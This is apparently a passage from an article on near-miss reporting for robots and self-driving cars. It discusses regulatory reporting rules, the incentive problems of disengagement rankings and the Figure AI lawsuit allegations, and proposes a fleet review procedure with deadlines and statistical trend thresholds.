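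In the United States, a company that makes or sells a consumer product must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours if it learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard, even if nobody has been hurt. A near-miss that exposed such a defect in a household robot could trigger this duty. But the company first has to recognise the defect, and the rule doesn't require it to count near-misses.

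California tried something closer to near-miss reporting for self-driving cars. Companies that tested them on public roads with a safety driver had to publish their *disengagements* every year, meaning the times when the technology failed and control passed to the driver, or when the driver had to take over for safety. Newspapers ranked the companies by miles per disengagement. The rankings rewarded companies for testing on easy roads and for deciding that a doubtful takeover hadn't been necessary. They could even have rewarded a driver for waiting a little longer before taking the wheel. In 2025 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed replacing these reports with more specific ones, including reports of system failures.

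A robot maker that published takeovers per hour would create the same incentives. Reports are more useful when no one is rewarded for a low number, which is one reason to publish causes and repairs alongside any rate.

It is hard for outsiders to see how companies handle near-misses in practice. Besides the punched refrigerator, Robert Gruendel's lawsuit against the humanoid maker Figure AI, filed in November 2025, alleges that the company had no formal incident-reporting system and no risk-assessment process for its robots when he arrived to lead robot safety. Gruendel claims that the company fired him in response to his safety warnings. Figure replied that it fired him for poor performance and that his allegations were falsehoods it would discredit in court. If Gruendel is right about the reporting system, nobody could work out from company records how often its robots nearly hurt someone.

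### A minimal procedure for a fleet

A maker with 1,000 kitchen arms in homes, each working five hours a day, would accumulate 150,000 operating hours a month. If protective stops were as frequent as in the first kitchen, the fleet would produce 72,000 of them a month, and watching each one for a minute would take 1,200 hours. Software therefore has to count the stops, and people should review only a selection.

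| Task | Who does it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Record every event that meets a fixed numerical definition, with the software version and hours worked | The arm's software | Immediately |
| Report a worrying event in their own words | Anyone who was present | Ten days, to qualify for protection |
| Read all human reports, the closest recorded events and a random sample, and assign causes | Two reviewers outside the product team | Five working days, or the same day if the danger continues |
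| Tell the household, and the supplier of any part involved | The reviewers | Five working days after the review |
| Count events by cause and software version for every 1,000 hours | An analyst | Every month |
| Repair the fault, restrict the arm, or state in writing why neither is necessary | One named safety officer, who can switch off a function in every arm | Ten working days after a trend appears |
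| Check that the count has fallen | Someone who did not design the repair | One month after the repair |
| Examine all decisions, including refusals | An outside reviewer | Every quarter |

Injuries take a different route. The arm stops, the maker preserves the recording, and the protection for reporters doesn't apply.

Several of these rules address failures at Washington. Under the fixed definition, reviewers can add a cause to an event but can't remove it from the count, so they can't explain events away one at a time, as reviewers at Washington did with the 874 flagged encounters. The NTSB has asked the FAA for a similar definition, a public database of close encounters, and a process for notifying those involved while the data still exist. It has also asked the Army to monitor its helicopters' flight data and to find out why its pilots don't file reports.

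The maker also has to decide in advance what counts as a trend. Suppose the fleet normally has 20 events a month in which a blade comes within 2 cm of someone, and the rule is to act at 30. The count would reach 30 by chance about once every four years. If the true rate doubled to 40, the count would have a 96% chance of reaching 30 in the first month. A maker that tracks ten causes this way should expect two or three false alarms a year, which one safety officer can handle. Any event that could have killed someone goes to the officer the same day, even if it isn't part of a trend.

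If the safety officer misses the ten-day deadline, the software should stop every arm from carrying blades until the officer decides. The controllers who wanted to move the helicopter route had no such rule, so their superiors faced no penalty for leaving the proposal unanswered.
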